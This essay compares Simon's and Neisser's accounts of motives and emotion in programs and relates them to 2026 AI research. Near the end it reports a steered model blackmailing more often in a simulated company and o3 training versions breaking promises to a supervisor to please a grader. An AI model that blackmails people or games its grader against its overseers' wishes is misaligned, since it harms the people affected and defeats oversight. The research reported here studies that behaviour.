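Once goals can end, others can wait in a queue. Someone who gets thirsty while writing a letter can finish the letter and then have a drink. Simon noted that a queue works only if meeting all the needs takes a small share of the available time. If need i arises every T_i hours and takes s_i hours to satisfy, the sum of all the s_i/T_i must be well below 1. An animal that feeds for one hour in every ten and drinks for a quarter of an hour in every five spends 15% of its time on the two needs, so the queue rarely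 builds up. Each need must also arise early enough to be met in time. Hunger, for example, has to begin while the body still has enough stored food to last through the search for more.

A queue handles motives one after another, but Neisser had said that people act on several at once. Simon's explanation was that a goal can have several criteria. His example was a hungry gentleman who dresses for dinner and uses a knife and fork to eat roast beef that he came by legally. In Simon's view, wearing a dinner jacket at the table is as much the man's goal as filling his stomach. Chess programs already weighed the safety of their pieces against control of the centre, and Simon saw no reason why they could not consider beauty too. He argued that any apparent single-mindedness in programs was largely due to programmers oversimplifying the criteria, not to the lack of a fundamental mechanism.

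Simon concluded that information-processing theories must have the properties on Neisser's list, and that this "can readily be done". Burck quotes Neisser's earlier denial that the multiplicity of motives is a "supplementary heuristic that can be readily incorporated into a problem-solving program". The two men agreed about what was missing but disagreed about whether a programmer could add it to a problem solver and leave the rest much as it was.

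### Criteria and motives

The motives in Simon's queue are independent, since hunger does not serve thirst, but they operate one at a time. The gentleman's criteria all apply at once, but they are conditions on a single activity. A motive can rule out a dinner, as a criterion can, but it can also lead him to do something else. If he cares about looking respectable, he will visit his tailor when he isn't hungry, and may go without dinner rather than appear in a torn jacket. Simon partly conceded this in a footnote, saying that he was considering only the short run and that satisfying hunger might in some sense be the more fundamental goal.

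The chess example is even weaker, because all of the program's criteria serve one end. It protects its pieces and controls the centre because both help it to win. Beaudoin and Sloman later said that such goals have only "derivative importance", as means to something else that matters.

A programmer could combine the two devices, so that each motive both starts activities and helps to judge those started by other motives. The program would then need a way to settle conflicts. One option is to give every action a single score, such as a weighted sum of how well it serves each motive. Beaudoin and Sloman objected that some motives, such as staying healthy and keeping up good relations with other people, cannot be measured on a common scale. If people ranked everything on one scale, anyone who preferred A to B and B to C would also prefer A to C, but they held that this is not always true of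 people's preferences. Simon's good-enough rule avoids the problem when some option passes every test. It does not help a dieter whose friend has cooked a rich dinner, because eating it fails one test and refusing it fails another.

To study such conflicts, Beaudoin and Sloman designed a simulated nursery in which a robot nursemaid looks after robot babies. The babies can fall into ditches, run down their batteries, or hit each other when crowded. Simpler robots called nannies report problems and carry out orders. The nursemaid cannot deal with every report, so it must decide which problems to think about. Each possible goal has an "insistence", a quick and fallible estimate of its importance and urgency, and a filter blocks the less insistent ones while the nursemaid is busy with something important.

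This was only a proposal, and Beaudoin was still writing the program. The nursemaid's goals are also less independent than a person's, because they all serve the babies' well-being. Still, the design supports Simon's view that a program might handle competing motives, and Neisser's view that they are a substantial addition. Twenty-four years after Simon's article, Beaudoin and Sloman judged that psychological models of motives were still not elaborate enough.

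### Interruption and emotion

A queue fails when something cannot wait, as when someone crossing a road hears a horn. Simon therefore added an interrupt mechanism, a process that detects urgent events and sets the current goal aside when one occurs. A loud noise, a bodily need or an anxious memory can trigger it. Simple versions already existed in programs such as EPAM, which modelled how people memorise syllables shown on a turning drum and could break off learning one syllable when the next appeared.

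Simon identified this mechanism with emotion. An interrupting event can replace a person's goals, arouse the body and produce feelings. Simon dealt mainly with the change of goals. In his theory, other people provoke strong emotions because they are the most active and unpredictable part of a person's surroundings. An experienced salesman finds customers less stressful than a novice does, because he can predict their responses.

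It also offers an answer to the researchers in Burck's article who saw no point in copying human emotion. One of them said that programmers could make a computer do many things, "including acting just as foolishly as any human being". Burck replied that the world is full of human beings, and that a machine working on a problem in which their motives matter must be told exactly what those motives are. His reply shows that the machine needs information about motives, but not that it needs motives of its own. Simon's theory goes further, because any machine with several urgent needs and limited attention would need some way to interrupt itself, whether or not anyone wanted it to resemble a person. That gives engineers a reason to copy alarm, but not grudges or superstitions.

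Interruption and emotion can also occur separately. Beaudoin and Sloman objected to a later theory that built on Simon's. They pointed out that people constantly change their plans without becoming emotional, and can do so even when the goal is very important. Simon admitted that his theory probably did not cover the intense emotion people may feel while listening to music, which does not come from interruption. Beaudoin and Sloman preferred to define emotional states by a tendency to interrupt. For example, someone in love has thoughts about the other person that tend to break through the attention filter, although a demanding task may keep them out for a while.

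A larger difference is that Simon explained one useful thing that emotion does, but not why thinking should never entirely lose its connection with feeling, as Neisser held. In Simon's theory, emotion interrupts thinking from outside, and the thinking between interruptions could be as unemotional as the General Problem Solver's. Simon also expected emotion to fade as a situation became familiar, so an expert's routine work might involve almost none. He ended by saying that theories could readily include both "emotions and feelings", although he had set feelings aside.

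### The Riemann hypothesis

Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem has come true, decades after his deadline. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that he found it with Claude, the company's large language model. Such a model is a network of artificial neurons that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and stores what it learns in billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the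 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof shows how good AI has become at solving problems, but not that Claude thinks like a person. Each of Neisser's three differences needs a separate test. Lean checks whether each line follows from earlier ones, so a proof can pass even if its author can't be curious or bored. Mathematicians had also decided long before that this problem was worth solving, just as people had chosen the Logic Theorist's theorems.

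### Growth after training

Modern models learn far more than Samuel's checkers program did. After learning to predict text, many go through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. At this stage a model's own thinking contributes to its development, much as Neisser said human thinking does.

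For most models this process stops on release. Tablan and Taylor (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, note that an agent which handles a difficult request today "starts from zero when it recurs tomorrow", because its weights no longer change. They gave models an external memory that turned each episode into written rules for later use. Success rates rose over repeated trials for both Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, but stayed level for the same models without the memory. This learning is useful, but in Piaget's terms it gives the model more to work with without developing the way it thinks.

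Changing the weights would be closer to growth, but new learning tends to overwrite old behaviour (catastrophic forgetting). *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports teaching Qwen3 models twenty facts, one after another. Varied examples helped the models use a new fact to answer unfamiliar questions more than strict repetition did. Sometimes a model stopped using a fact in its answers even though its weights still held a trace of it.

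Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the forgetting to the numbers a model uses to score each possible next word or piece of a word. Words that rarely appeared in the new material were affected most. A small change to the training procedure prevented between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable. People forget too, but a child who learns French does not usually lose the ability to count. Current models can grow in Neisser's sense during training, but they do not yet keep growing reliably through use.

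### Emotion inside language models

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for emotion inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which gave them a pattern, or vector, for that emotion. The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the vectors' activity changed even if only the dose in the sentence was different.

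The researchers then strengthened or weakened these vectors to test whether they affected the model's behavior. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and strengthening the "hostile" vector made it less likely to. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that in a simulated company, strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised the model's rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, while steering the other way reduced it to zero.

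Neisser's charge that programs lack any connection between thinking and emotion is therefore out of date, at least if a connection means that something emotion-like affects decisions. Sofroniew and colleagues did not claim that the model feels anything. They found no lasting emotional state, and the same vectors represented the emotions of the model's own persona, the user and fictional characters. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) explains how such patterns might exist without feeling. Human writing is full of relationships among fear, anger and joy, and a model that learns to predict that writing may pick them up. Internal states that tracked the model's own history and could not be explained by what people had written would be better evidence that the emotions belonged to the model.

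Goldenberg and Gross, both psychologists, proposed a test close to Simon's theory. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They argued that Claude's emotion vectors change what it writes without reorganising its processing in this way, because the structure of the computation stays fixed each time the model produces a piece of text. This is a fair criticism of the evidence so far, but the question remains open. A model writes a long answer in many steps, and what it writes early on can change what it attends to later. Sofroniew and colleagues noticed that vectors such as "unsettled" became active when the model repeatedly checked its work. Nobody has shown that the vector caused the checking, but researchers could test this by strengthening the vector and measuring how long the model keeps going.

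Under Simon's theory, a lasting change of goal would be emotional behaviour whether or not the model felt anything. Neisser's standard is stricter, since he said that human thinking begins in emotion. A language model instead learns about emotion from people's descriptions of it.

### Five values and one grader

OpenAI now says it wants its models to weigh several aims at once. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, lists them as being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, facilitating human agency, and acting with care. He adds that they are "frequently in conflict".

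Neisser's warning about social decisions rested on a weakness of computers, that people could rely on them only in situations the programmer had foreseen. On this point, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". In one example, a user wants to send an angry email that they might later regret. The model can point this out but should leave the decision to the user.

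The values are closer to the gentleman's criteria than to independent motives, because the user usually supplies the task and the values guide how the model carries it out. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The Spec describes what OpenAI wants, which may differ from what training produces. The company said its current models did not yet fully follow the new version, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

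Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested what reinforcement learning had produced in versions of OpenAI's o3 model. A model that tries to do what its developers want and one that tries to please its grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the two are hard to tell apart. Anyone studying Clarkson's trust officer faces the same difficulty.

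To separate the two, the researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it complete its task. A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when the grader in the documents rewarded completion, and 9% when the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

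These versions had received no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend was also weaker on some other coding tasks. Still, the experiment found a possible new source of single-mindedness. In 1963 a program served one goal because its programmer had arranged its routines that way. In this experiment, training could favour the aim of pleasing the grader whenever it led to high scores, without anyone having to program it as the top goal.

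The results do not prove that the late version had only one motive. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal. People also behave differently when they think someone is marking their work, and a student who writes what the examiner likes may still care about the subject.
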